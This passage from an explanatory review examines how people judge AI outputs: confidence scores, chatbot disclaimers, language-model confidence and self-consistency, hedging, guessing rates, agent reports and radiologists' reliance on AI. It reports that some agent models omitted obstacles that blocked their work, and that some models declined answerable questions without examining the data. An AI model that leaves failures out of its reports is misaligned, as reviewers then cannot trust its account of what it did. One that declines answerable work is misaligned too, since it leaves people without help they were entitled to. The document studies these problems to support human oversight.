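Wang's summary is right that the overall figure did little, since people who read it followed the AI more often but not more selectively. However, the summary omits that ordinary confidence scores did at least as well as figures for similar cases. The benefit of figures for similar cases was also small, at about one more correct answer in 40 than when people saw the prediction alone. The people without an AI took part in a separate batch, so comparisons with them are less reliable than they would be in a fully randomised experiment.

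The summary also describes the figures for similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was "wrong but confident", but the original results don't support this. The researchers had chosen the AI's eight mistakes so that both kinds of score were suitably low for four of them and misleadingly high for the other four. People followed both kinds of score, whether or not the scores were right. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who also saw the figure for similar cases had 45% lower odds of following the wrong advice when the figure was low, and 88% higher odds when it was misleadingly high. Misleadingly high confidence scores nearly tripled the odds, but the difference between the confidence-score group and the similar-cases group wasn't statistically significant.

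Accuracy figures for similar cases are also useful only if the past cases really are similar. A program that groups animals by weight would put the horse with the heaviest dogs and report an accuracy near 100% for "similar animals". A safer display would give the number of past cases and show some of them. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), participants who saw two similar examples beside each prediction tended to notice whether the AI had got those examples wrong. A vet who saw two Great Danes beside the horse would immediately see that they were not a useful comparison.

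### Replacing "AI can make mistakes"

General-purpose chatbots have no fixed range of cases, so their makers usually rely on a brief disclaimer. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether more specific information works better. They showed 500 adults in the United States five scripted conversations in which a chatbot answered questions about health or offered support. Of these participants, 116 saw no warning except the usual line at the bottom of the screen.

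The other 384 first read a series of cards. Each card described a risk, gave an example of a bad answer and explained what was wrong with it. Some cards covered the risks of language models in general, and others covered their risks in health. Half of the versions also explained how language models work and why this leads to errors.

The cards lowered trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. Cards about health lowered it more than general cards did, but the explanations of how the models work made no clear difference. After reading the cards, people were less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions and for advice on living with an impairment, but they still preferred the chatbot for emotional companionship.

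None of the versions made people more confident that they could decide when to rely on a chatbot. Their average confidence was slightly lower than with the standard disclaimer (3.85 against 3.97), a difference that could be due to chance. In their written comments, many promised to be careful and verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. Some drew the wrong lesson from the examples, and one took a card about privacy to mean that the AI could retrieve a real person's medical records.

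The cards' effects depended on what people already knew. Zhou and colleagues measured AI literacy with two factual questions. Among people who saw only the standard disclaimer, those who scored lowest trusted chatbots most and felt surest about when to use them. The cards reduced trust most in this low-scoring group. They made people who scored well more confident in deciding when to rely on a chatbot, but made people who don't enjoy analytical thinking less confident.

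The result for confidence and literacy is fairly strong (p = 0.001), but the one for trust and literacy is weaker (p = 0.033) because the researchers ran a number of such exploratory tests, and one or two might reach that level by chance. A loss of confidence isn't necessarily bad, since someone who knows little about chatbots may be right to become less sure when to use them.

The experiment measured only attitudes. Participants weren't asked to accept or reject any answers, so the experiment can't show whether the cards would have helped them catch a wrong one. A card that lowers trust in every answer equally would reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, as the warnings in Singapore did.

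### Warnings and experience

Seeing a system's errors may also fail to teach people where it is unreliable. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people used an AI less after seeing it make more errors, but whether the errors came on easy or hard tasks made no significant difference. They seem to have learned how often the AI failed but made little use of where it failed. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested an exercise meant to teach people where an AI fails by having them look for its weaknesses. Across all the study's groups, participants still underestimated the AI, and they were right 64% of the time when always following it would have given 80%.

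Radiologists are also slow to learn from experience that a program has a problem with rare cases. Suppose 1 patient in 200 has a surgical clip, and the program gets a fifth of these patients wrong. A radiologist will see one such error per 1,000 patients on average, and may never find out that it was an error. Even after finding out, the radiologist can't tell from one example whether the clip caused it. A radiologist can learn about the problem on the first day from a single line in the instructions, provided the developer has tested for it and the radiologist remembers the line when a clip appears.

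A limitation statement can't cover a fault that develops after its publication, such as the one in the heart-sound trial. Reviewers can learn of such a fault from experience, provided they find out which outputs were wrong. An organisation that matches past scores with outcomes for its reviewers could use the same records to keep the statement up to date.

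## Confidence expressed by language models

People ask language models about almost anything, so a reviewer often has no record of how a model did on similar questions and has only the answer and any signs of confidence that come with it. Suppose a housing adviser asks a model how many weeks' notice a landlord must give a tenant, and the model answers "eight". The adviser could get four signals about this answer: the probability the model assigned to "eight" as the next word, a confidence figure that the model states when asked, the agreement among repeated answers, and hedging words. These signals measure different things and can easily conflict.

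### What each signal measures

A language model writes by calculating a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. If "eight" had a probability of 90% and "four" had 6%, software could show the adviser the 90%. This is the chance that the model would write "eight" at that point in the text, so it depends on wording as well as facts. If the model were equally likely to write "eight weeks", "8 weeks" or "56 days", each would get about 33%, although all three mean the same thing. The probability can also be far too high, because once a model has written out a mistaken calculation that ends in eight, it is almost certain to write "eight" next.

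The adviser can also ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The model produces this number in the same way as the rest of its text, so the answers it rates 95 aren't necessarily right 95% of the time.

To measure agreement, software puts the same question to the model several times. Models usually choose each word partly at random, so the answers can differ. If eight out of ten answers are the same, the agreement is 80%. Agreement measures consistency, not accuracy, so a model that learned an outdated rule may give the same outdated answer all ten times.

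A hedge such as "probably eight weeks" may not reflect a separate measurement of uncertainty, and the absence of a hedge is even less informative because models seldom hedge. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), three OpenAI models picked out puzzle pieces that a person had described. The models hedged on less than 1% of turns. When they saw the pieces as images, they asked a clarifying question on between 3.5% and 16.7% of turns, although they often chose the wrong piece.

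### How well the signals work

The puzzle experiments also allow a comparison between next-word probabilities and stated confidence. GPT-4.1, the oldest of the three models, chose the right piece 53% of the time, but the next-word probability of its choice averaged 97%. The researchers then asked it separately to divide its confidence among all the available pieces. It gave the piece it had chosen 55% on average, and the calibration error fell from 44 points to 15. Discrimination hardly changed, with an AUC of 0.64 for the next-word probability and 0.65 for the stated figures. A reviewer who saw the stated figures could therefore estimate the model's error rate much more accurately, but would be no better at identifying which choices were wrong.

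The models' stated uncertainty also barely changed when researchers added pieces that looked like the right one, even though the error rate rose from 19% to 50%. Confidence tended to shift to a single look-alike instead of spreading over several.

According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Their next-word probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones considerably better than their stated confidence does.

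Stated confidence is more useful in some recent models. *EarthRecord* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents four decades of raw satellite data and asked how the land had changed, for example whether a lake had shrunk. Each agent submitted a confidence figure with its answer. The AUC was 0.85 for GPT-6.1 Terra, 0.79 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.78 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.67 for Gemini 3 Flash. At AUCs like the first three, stated confidence can help a reviewer decide which answers to check first.

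On very hard problems, a language model's confidence estimates can be far too high. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. The model put its chance of resolving them at 62% on average but resolved only 10%. More often than not, it gave higher chances to the conjectures it resolved than to the others, so its estimates were of some use for ranking the conjectures, though not as literal probabilities.

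Stated confidence also failed to rank answers reliably by correctness in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), which tested models on guessing authors' ages from their writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated an average confidence of 88 and was slightly more confident when it was wrong (r = −0.14). GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 62, with no relation between confidence and correctness. Claude Fable 5 averaged 68, with a weak relation in the right direction (r = 0.12). Someone who saw only the confidence score could have guessed which model produced it more reliably than whether the answer was right. Guessing ages is a narrow and unusual task, so this result is weak evidence about other uses, such as legal questions.

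Even on an ordinary task, the same confidence score from two models can mean different things. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had models read values from chart images and reason with them.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98 | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 | 84% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89 | 97% |

A reviewer who had learned from GPT-5.6 Sol that 98 meant "nearly always right" would trust Gemini too much, and one who took Claude's 89 literally would trust it too little. Good calibration on easy questions also may not carry over to hard ones. Sánchez gave the models a folder of financial documents in which some questions required five linked look-ups among irrelevant files. On those questions the models were right between 38% and 71% of the time, and Sánchez describes their confidence as the same whether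 they were right or wrong. (Sánchez works for a company, Toryx, and warns that some of the paper's results depend on how the answers are graded.)

### When a model agrees with itself

People usually give a consistent answer when they know something, so high agreement among a model's repeated answers looks like strong evidence that the answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports a test of this in which 53 members of a graduate computer science course put each question to a model 50 times. The questions included graduate-level multiple-choice problems with four options.

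GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of these problems, and 48% of those highly consistent answers were wrong. When the smaller GPT-4.1 mini wrote out its reasoning first, 28% of its answers at that level of consistency were wrong. In a much smaller check with 48 questions and ten repetitions, 36% of Claude Opus 4.7's highly consistent answers were wrong, as were 20% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. All of these models are older than the best ones available in late 2026, and some of the questions may have had a wrong answer key, which would make the models look worse than they were.

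In every comparison in the main study, answers that a model gave more consistently were still right more often, so a reviewer has good reason to check when a model keeps changing its answer. But an answer that never changes can still be a repeated mistake. Some of the consistency also came from keeping the options in the same order. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 mini gave the same answer in every order on only 35% of the questions. Repeating a question is therefore a better test if the reviewer changes the order of the options or the wording.

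A reviewer also shouldn't count agreement from a different company's model as independent evidence. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 shared questions that both got wrong. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would have matched on about five.

### Fluency and length

In conversation, people who don't know an answer often hesitate, stay vague or say little. A language model can produce a smooth, detailed paragraph about a law that doesn't exist, because its training rewards likely text and a false sentence can be as likely as a true one. Fluency is therefore not evidence that the model's claims are true.

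The length of an explanation is also a poor guide to whether the answer is correct. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, suggest two reasons why explanations sound so sure. Developers tune models towards answers that people prefer, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. A model also generates its explanation after its answer, so the wording may support that answer even when it is wrong.

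Their experiments measured how much readers' confidence in a model's answers differed from the model's own. In the first experiment, 122 people read questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini had answered trivia questions. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which they calculated from next-word probabilities and didn't show to the participants.

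| | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but the text conveyed hardly any of it to the reader. People were also poorly calibrated in the GPT-3.5 experiments, with a calibration error of about 29 points, mostly because they overestimated the model's accuracy.

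In the second experiment, another 179 people saw explanations that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The researchers also varied the length. For GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34, while the briefest version gave only the answer and the statement of confidence. People reasonably trusted the answer more when the wording was more confident. They also trusted it more when the explanation was longer, although the extra length didn't help them spot mistakes. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference too small to mean much.

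The researchers then examined what happens when the wording matches the model's internal confidence. From their existing data, they selected the cases in which a participant had happened to see "not sure" when the model's confidence was low, "somewhat sure" when it was middling and "sure" when it was high. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than in the first experiment. The evidence for this second improvement was very strong for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, where the data favoured an improvement over no improvement by more than 100 to 1. For PaLM 2 the ratio was only about 6 to 1.

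Matched wording improved participants' estimates, but it didn't make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They could tell that the model might be wrong but didn't know the right answer. A reviewer at work can often look it up, so the same warning could be more useful there.

### Hedges that help and hedges that don't

*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared first-person hedges with impersonal ones. According to the summary in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on the model when it was wrong, while impersonal wording such as "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

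It matters even more whether the hedges appear beside the wrong answers. Poelitz and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with 210 people, who read recordings of the puzzle task and judged GPT-4.1's moves. Each person saw one of five versions of the same moves. The model chose the right piece only 36% of the time, so a careful partner should have rejected most moves.

| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
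|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message and a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| Message, description and hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% |
| Message, description and hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. These messages were vague and often just repeated the person's instruction, which could describe more than one move. A precise description helped because people could compare it with what they had asked for. It didn't make the model sound less confident, so people must have caught the mistakes by checking the content.

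Well-placed hedges helped further, but the researchers had placed them by looking at the correct answers, which no real system could do. When they used the model's own uncertainty instead, 29 of the 42 hedges (69%) fell on wrong moves. Random placement would have done almost as well, since 64% of all the moves were wrong. People still took the misplaced hedges seriously, accepting 49% of the right moves that carried one, compared with 87% among people who saw the same moves without it.

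The participants' mistake was a sensible response to a bad signal. An organisation that records outcomes can check whether hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged ones. If they aren't, reviewers should ignore the hedges.

### Marking a word, a step or the whole answer

A single confidence score may be of little help for a long answer, which can contain ten correct statements and one mistake. Villavicencio and colleagues compared three ways of showing uncertainty in an experiment published in May 2026. In it, 192 people without medical jobs answered eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on half of them. One group saw no uncertainty information. A second saw one score for the whole answer, taken from the model's stated confidence. A third saw individual words shaded red according to their next-word probability. The fourth saw a diagram of the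 reasoning, with a separate score for each argument for or against the answer. Everyone could open links in the answer or search the web.

People who saw shaded words agreed with the model more often than people who saw no uncertainty information (73% against 67%). Agreement rose by about six points both when the model was right (from 83% to 89%) and when it was wrong (from 52% to 57%), and people's own answers were no more accurate. This may be because shading a few words makes the unshaded ones look verified. Also, a low next-word probability may mean only that the model could have phrased the sentence differently, and a false statement can consist entirely of likely words.

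The diagram of reasoning steps didn't raise agreement, but it reduced checking. People who saw it clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Some may have felt less need to check because the diagram included arguments on both sides. But the arguments and their scores came from the same model as the answer, so they couldn't replace an outside source.

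Less checking didn't measurably reduce accuracy here. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups. The questions were hard enough that searching didn't always help, and one participant who described checking carefully got only half of them right. Skipping checks would probably reduce accuracy more in a job where a reviewer can find the answer in a file or a statute.

A tool can also direct attention to the passages that most need checking. *U-Lens* groups uncertain passages, ranks them and suggests what to do about each. In an experiment with 18 people, participants verified answers more efficiently with it than with confidence cues alone. The sample is very small, but the design addresses the problem of deciding where to start when 30 words are marked in red.

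### Explaining the uncertainty

If a bare number is hard to use, the system could explain why it is uncertain. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this on fact-checking. In the study, 208 people saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict of true or false, a certainty percentage and two documents they could open. One group also read why the AI was uncertain, for example because the documents conflicted. Another read an ordinary explanation of the verdict, and a third read no explanation. People then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

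Explaining the uncertainty made no significant difference to how often people used the verdicts. They used wrong verdicts 32% of the time when given an explanation of the uncertainty, 39% when given an explanation of the verdict and 36% when given neither. Explanations did reduce how much people read. Without one, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Some participants found the uncertainty explanations contradictory and confusing.

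The certainty percentage was easy to misread. The researchers had based it on entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread over the possible answers. If a system defines certainty as 1 minus the entropy in bits, for example, a verdict with a probability of 82% gets a certainty of only 31%. One screen labeled a claim about windmills false, with 31% certainty. A reader might conclude that the claim had a 69% chance of being true, but then the system should have labeled it true.

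People used high-certainty verdicts more often than low-certainty ones (63% against 47%), although the researchers had balanced the eight claims so that both kinds were wrong equally often. The evidence documents probably helped people tell right verdicts from wrong ones. People used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and they named the documents as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else on the screen. Nearly everyone opened the documents, perhaps because it took one click and no web search.

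### Guessing when the answer is missing

A model can also decline to answer, and some models do this far more readily than others. When a model doesn't answer a factual question correctly, it has either given a wrong answer or declined, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often it gives a wrong answer. The firm calls this the "hallucination rate", a confusing name because it isn't the share of answers that are wrong. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, a setting that lets the model work longest on each question. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

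To calculate that share, a reviewer also needs to know how often the model is right. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, but one guesses on 59% of the remaining 40 and the other on 4%.

| | Guesses on 59% | Guesses on 4% |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answers** | 60 | 60 |
| **Wrong answers** | 23.6 | 1.6 |
| **Questions declined** | 16.4 | 38.4 |
| **Share of answers given that are wrong** | 28% | 3% |

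The housing adviser would find a mistake in more than one in four of the first model's answers, but in only about one in 40 of the second's. A buyer who compared only the number of right answers would miss this difference. With the second model, however, the adviser would have to look up 38 questions without its help. If both models got 90 questions right, the shares of wrong answers would fall to about 6% and 0.4%, so the guessing rate matters most where a model is weak. The guessing rate is likely to differ at another effort setting or for another kind of question.

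Declining to answer can also be misleading. Zhang and colleagues included 12 satellite questions for which the data were insufficient. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered "insufficient evidence" in all 36 attempts at these questions, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in only 5 of 36. But GPT-6 Astra and two related models also gave that answer in 46% to 67% of their attempts at a set of questions that did have answers, mostly without looking at any images. Claude Opus 5.5 reliably solved nearly half of the questions that GPT-6 Astra always declined. A reviewer who reads "insufficient evidence" should therefore check what the model examined before declining.

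### When an agent reports no problem

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, such as opening files, running programs and writing a final report. The reviewer often sees only the report, and if it mentions no difficulty, would naturally assume there was none.

*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra did. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. A reviewer who uses the same models through another company's product can't assume that product contains similar instructions.

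A clean report, meaning one that mentions no problems, is more reliable when the agent reports more of the problems it meets. Suppose an agent does 100 jobs and obstacles leave 20 of them incomplete. If it reports 15 of the 20, then 5 of the 85 clean reports are wrong, or about 6%. If it reports only 5, then 15 of the 95 clean reports are wrong, or about 16%. If it never reports an obstacle, all 100 reports are clean and 20% are wrong, so a clean report doesn't help the reviewer judge whether a job was completed.

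The reviewer can ask for evidence that would look different if the work had failed. Sánchez recommends "receipts", which link each claim to the document that supports it. Suppose an agent is asked to add up twelve invoices, but one file is missing. The reviewer can't see this from the total alone, but a list of the invoices with the amount taken from each would have only eleven lines.

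## Subject expertise and knowledge of one's own accuracy

A reviewer can tell from the eleven-line list that an invoice is missing only if they know there should be twelve. A score can't supply this kind of knowledge. Someone who knows the subject can recognise an implausible output, as a radiologist would if a program labelled an apple a prosthesis.

Subject expertise also gives the reviewer independent evidence about the case. For example, a pale patch on a chest X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough points towards pneumonia, and its absence makes cancer more likely, but a program that receives only the image has no information about the cough.

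In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of various abnormalities on chest X-rays. The radiologists sometimes saw the patient's clinical history, sometimes the predictions of an AI that used only the image, and sometimes both or neither. The researchers took the average opinion of five chest specialists as the correct answer. Access to the history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. Access to the AI's predictions made no significant difference on average, although the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

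### Job title, years of experience and measured ability

Organisations can easily check a reviewer's job title and years of experience, but neither shows how often the person is right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as they began to use an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Some rejected half of the clots it flagged, while others accepted almost all. Unless their patients differed a great deal, these radiologists can't all have been using the AI well, even though they had the same job.

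Measured ability is how well a person does on cases with known answers. In the chest X-ray experiment, the AI's AUC of 0.85 was better than that of 78% of the radiologists. Trusting their own judgement over the AI's would therefore have been good general advice for about one radiologist in five and bad advice for the rest.

People also vary widely in how well they can tell faces apart. In *The influence of face recognition ability and race* (2026), Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues gave nearly 4,000 people a standard test of this ability and compared their judgements of facial similarity with those of six face recognition systems. People who scored higher on the test agreed more with the algorithms. Agreement sometimes also depended on whether the faces were Black or white, and this effect differed between systems. Dobolyi argues in CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an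 AI mistake?* (2026) that organisations need "a measure of how good a person is at this task", just as they do for an AI model.

But the study measured only agreement with the algorithm, not whether people catch its mistakes. A false match usually involves two strangers who look alike, and a reviewer who sees resemblance exactly as the algorithm does would approve it. Strong face recognisers may well catch more false matches than other people, since they are better at telling faces apart.

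### Who follows wrong advice?

The clearest recent evidence that training protects reviewers comes from an experiment published in October 2026. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 radiology residents (doctors training to become radiologists). Ten were in their first three years, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging.

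Each resident read written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, for a total of 300 evaluations. Every case came with the AI's estimate of the cancer risk. In half of the evaluations, this estimate was deliberately wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. The residents assigned each case a BI-RADS category, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images, and decided what to do next, such as ordering a biopsy.

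Misleading estimates reduced the early-stage residents' rate of correct management decisions from 77% to 45%, and from 92% to 48% for cancers. The advanced residents' decisions hardly changed. The odds that an advanced resident followed a misleading estimate were about a tenth of the odds for an early-stage resident (odds ratio 0.09, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.30).

Advanced residents were also better at telling accurate AI estimates from misleading ones. On a five-point scale, their median confidence in the AI's estimate was 5 when it was accurate and 1 when it was misleading, compared with 4 and 3 for early-stage residents. Even when residents had put a case in the right BI-RADS category, they changed their management decision to fit a misleading AI estimate 19% of the time.

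*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that is much less reassuring about experience. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with BI-RADS suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Readers and what they decided | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
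|---|---|---|
| **Early-stage residents:** what to do next | 77% | 45% |
| **Advanced residents:** what to do next | 91% | 89% |
| **Inexperienced radiologists:** BI-RADS category | 80% | 20% |
| **Moderately experienced radiologists:** BI-RADS category | 81% | 25% |
| **Very experienced radiologists:** BI-RADS category | 82% | 46% |

Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than their colleagues did, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong. Fourth-year residents appeared much harder to mislead than radiologists with long careers, which would be odd if true, and differences between the study designs probably explain much of the gap.

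The residents read a description in which someone had already found and named the abnormality, so they could compare the AI's estimate with what they had learned about such findings. The radiologists had to find the abnormality themselves in a real image. They had also just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, whereas about half the estimates the residents received were misleading. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues warn against applying their result to reading actual images. All the advanced residents had both more years of training and a breast rotation, so it is unclear which of the two protected them.

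Experience may protect reviewers less when the AI misses something than when it raises a false alarm. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the British breast screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly found nothing. They looked at these mammograms fewer times and more briefly. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that they handled the AI's false alarms well. A false alarm gives an expert a specific spot to check. When the AI marks nothing, the expert has to search the whole image, and knowing what a cancer looks like helps little if the search is less careful.

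Warnings don't reliably prevent such errors either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after the researchers told them the system was unreliable.

Experiments with many planted errors can't show whether an AI does more good than harm overall. AuntMinnieEurope reports the eye-tracking study alongside another from the same month, in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate towards that of breast specialists. Agarwal and colleagues cite an analysis of their own chest X-ray data in which neither years of experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted how much a radiologist gained from it.

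### Is the AI or the reviewer more likely to be right?

When a reviewer and an AI disagree, the reviewer has to ask, "Is the AI or am I more likely to be right on this case?" General accuracy often can't settle this. Suppose both answer the same yes-or-no question in 100 cases:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer right** | 65 | 15 |
| **Reviewer wrong** | 15 | 5 |

The reviewer and the AI are each right 80 times alone. They disagree on 30 cases, and exactly one of them is right in each. A reviewer who always chose correctly between them would get those 30 right, plus the 65 that both get right, for a total of 95. A reviewer who tossed a coin whenever they disagreed would get about 15 of the 30 right, for a total of about 80. Always following the AI or always overriding it also gives 80. The AI therefore improves the results only if the reviewer chooses better than chance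 on the disagreements. Choosing correctly on 20 of the 30 would give 85.

The table also shows that further checks are most useful on the 30 cases where the two disagree. A reviewer who investigated all of them and always found the truth would get 95 of the 100 cases right. The remaining five mistakes are among the 70 cases on which both agree.

If the AI is more accurate than the reviewer, settling their disagreements by coin toss gives worse results than always accepting the AI's answer. Suppose the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and the reviewer in 70, with only the AI right in 25 and only the reviewer right in 5. Tossing a coin whenever they disagree would give 80 correct answers on average, compared with 90 from always accepting the AI's answer. When only one of them is right, the odds are 5 to 1 that it is the AI, so the reviewer needs a specific reason to override it. Good reasons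 include a low score from a program whose low scores usually mean mistakes, a surgical clip that the program's tests left out, or a fact about the patient that the program never received.

A reviewer's feeling of certainty is a good reason to override an AI only if that feeling is reliable. Suppose an AI with well-calibrated scores gives an 80% chance of a fracture, and a doctor is 90% sure that there is no fracture. Overriding the AI makes sense if the doctor is right nine times in ten when feeling this sure, but if the doctor is right only seven times in ten, the AI is more likely to be right (leaving base rates aside). The doctor therefore needs to know how often each of them is right at their level of confidence.

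Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, used the data from the 227 radiologists to test whether this kind of self-knowledge matters. For each radiologist, Martin calculated the gap between average confidence and average accuracy without the AI.

Across 15 types of finding, the radiologists' accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose gap was smaller by one standard deviation gained about 0.5 percentage points more from the AI, roughly as much as the average gain. Less accurate radiologists also gained more, but this was clear only after Martin took calibration into account. In an earlier experiment, Martin and coauthors found the same pattern among members of the public who judged whether people in photographs were over 21.

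This evidence is only suggestive. It shows a correlation, so improving a radiologist's calibration might not increase the gain. The result also isn't statistically significant when calibration is measured by expected calibration error (p = 0.24).

Martin's main measure also leaves out discrimination. A radiologist who is 90% confident about every finding and right about 90% of them has a gap of zero, but this confidence does not help anyone decide whom to believe in a disagreement.

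An organisation may be able to help its reviewers by looking for patterns in past cases. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) presents a method for finding groups of cases in which human judgement is likely to improve an algorithm's predictions. A hospital could use such a method to tell its radiologists in which kinds of cases they are usually right when they disagree with the algorithm.

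### Counting the same evidence twice

Perfect choice gives 95 correct answers in the first table because the reviewer and the AI mostly make different mistakes. If they were both right in 78 cases and both wrong in 18, each would still be right 80 times, but perfect choice would give only 82 correct answers. People and programs that examine the same image are likely to share some mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

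Suppose 10% of the patients sent for an X-ray have pneumonia. A radiologist sees a shadow that is nine times as common in patients with pneumonia as in the others. By Bayes' rule, the odds rise from 1/9 to 1, so the chance of pneumonia is 50%. Then the AI flags pneumonia, and its alerts are also nine times as common in patients who have it. Multiplying the odds by nine again raises the chance to 90%.

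As with the brain scans, this is correct only if the two findings are independent. If the AI would flag every such shadow whatever its cause, the alert adds no information and the chance is still 50%. In practice the chance is usually somewhere in between, because the AI may detect details the radiologist overlooked. A cough is more likely to be separate evidence. If coughs are three times as common when the shadow is pneumonia as when it has another cause, a cough raises the chance from 50% to 75%.

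Double counting can even move a reviewer's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI gives a patient a 30% chance of a disease that 10% of patients have. On its own, this score is a reason for more suspicion. But a radiologist who has already seen a large shadow and estimates the chance at 60% would expect a higher score if the disease were present, so the 30% score can be a reason to lower the estimate. A radiologist who treats the score as new evidence, independent of the shadow, will raise the estimate instead.

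Agarwal and colleagues found signs of this mistake in their experiment, which they first published in 2023 and last revised in August 2026. They described how radiologists combined the two sources of evidence with this formula:

log-odds of the final estimate = d × log-odds of the radiologist's own estimate + b × log of the AI's likelihood ratio

Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would have b = d = 1 and would adjust the AI's likelihood ratio for what they had already seen in the image. In the version that best fit the data, radiologists used the AI's full likelihood ratio, as if it were independent of their own reading, and also gave the AI too little weight (b = 0.26, d = 0.88).

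For example, a radiologist whose own estimate is 20% has log-odds of −1.39. If the AI's likelihood ratio is 9, its logarithm is 2.20. The formula gives 0.88 × (−1.39) + 0.26 × 2.20 = −0.65, or a final estimate of 34%. The right answer is 69% if the AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's, but still 20% if it only repeats what the radiologist has already seen.

These two mistakes don't cancel out, even though one gives the AI too much credit and the other too little. Someone who only underweights the AI still moves in the right direction, just not far enough, and would benefit from its advice. Treating the evidence as independent can move them in the wrong direction. The researchers estimate that this happened in 22.5% of assessments, and in those cases the AI's predictions made radiologists less accurate.

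This explains a pattern in the results. The AI's predictions helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, but did harm when the AI was uncertain. They helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that there was no abnormality. On average, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

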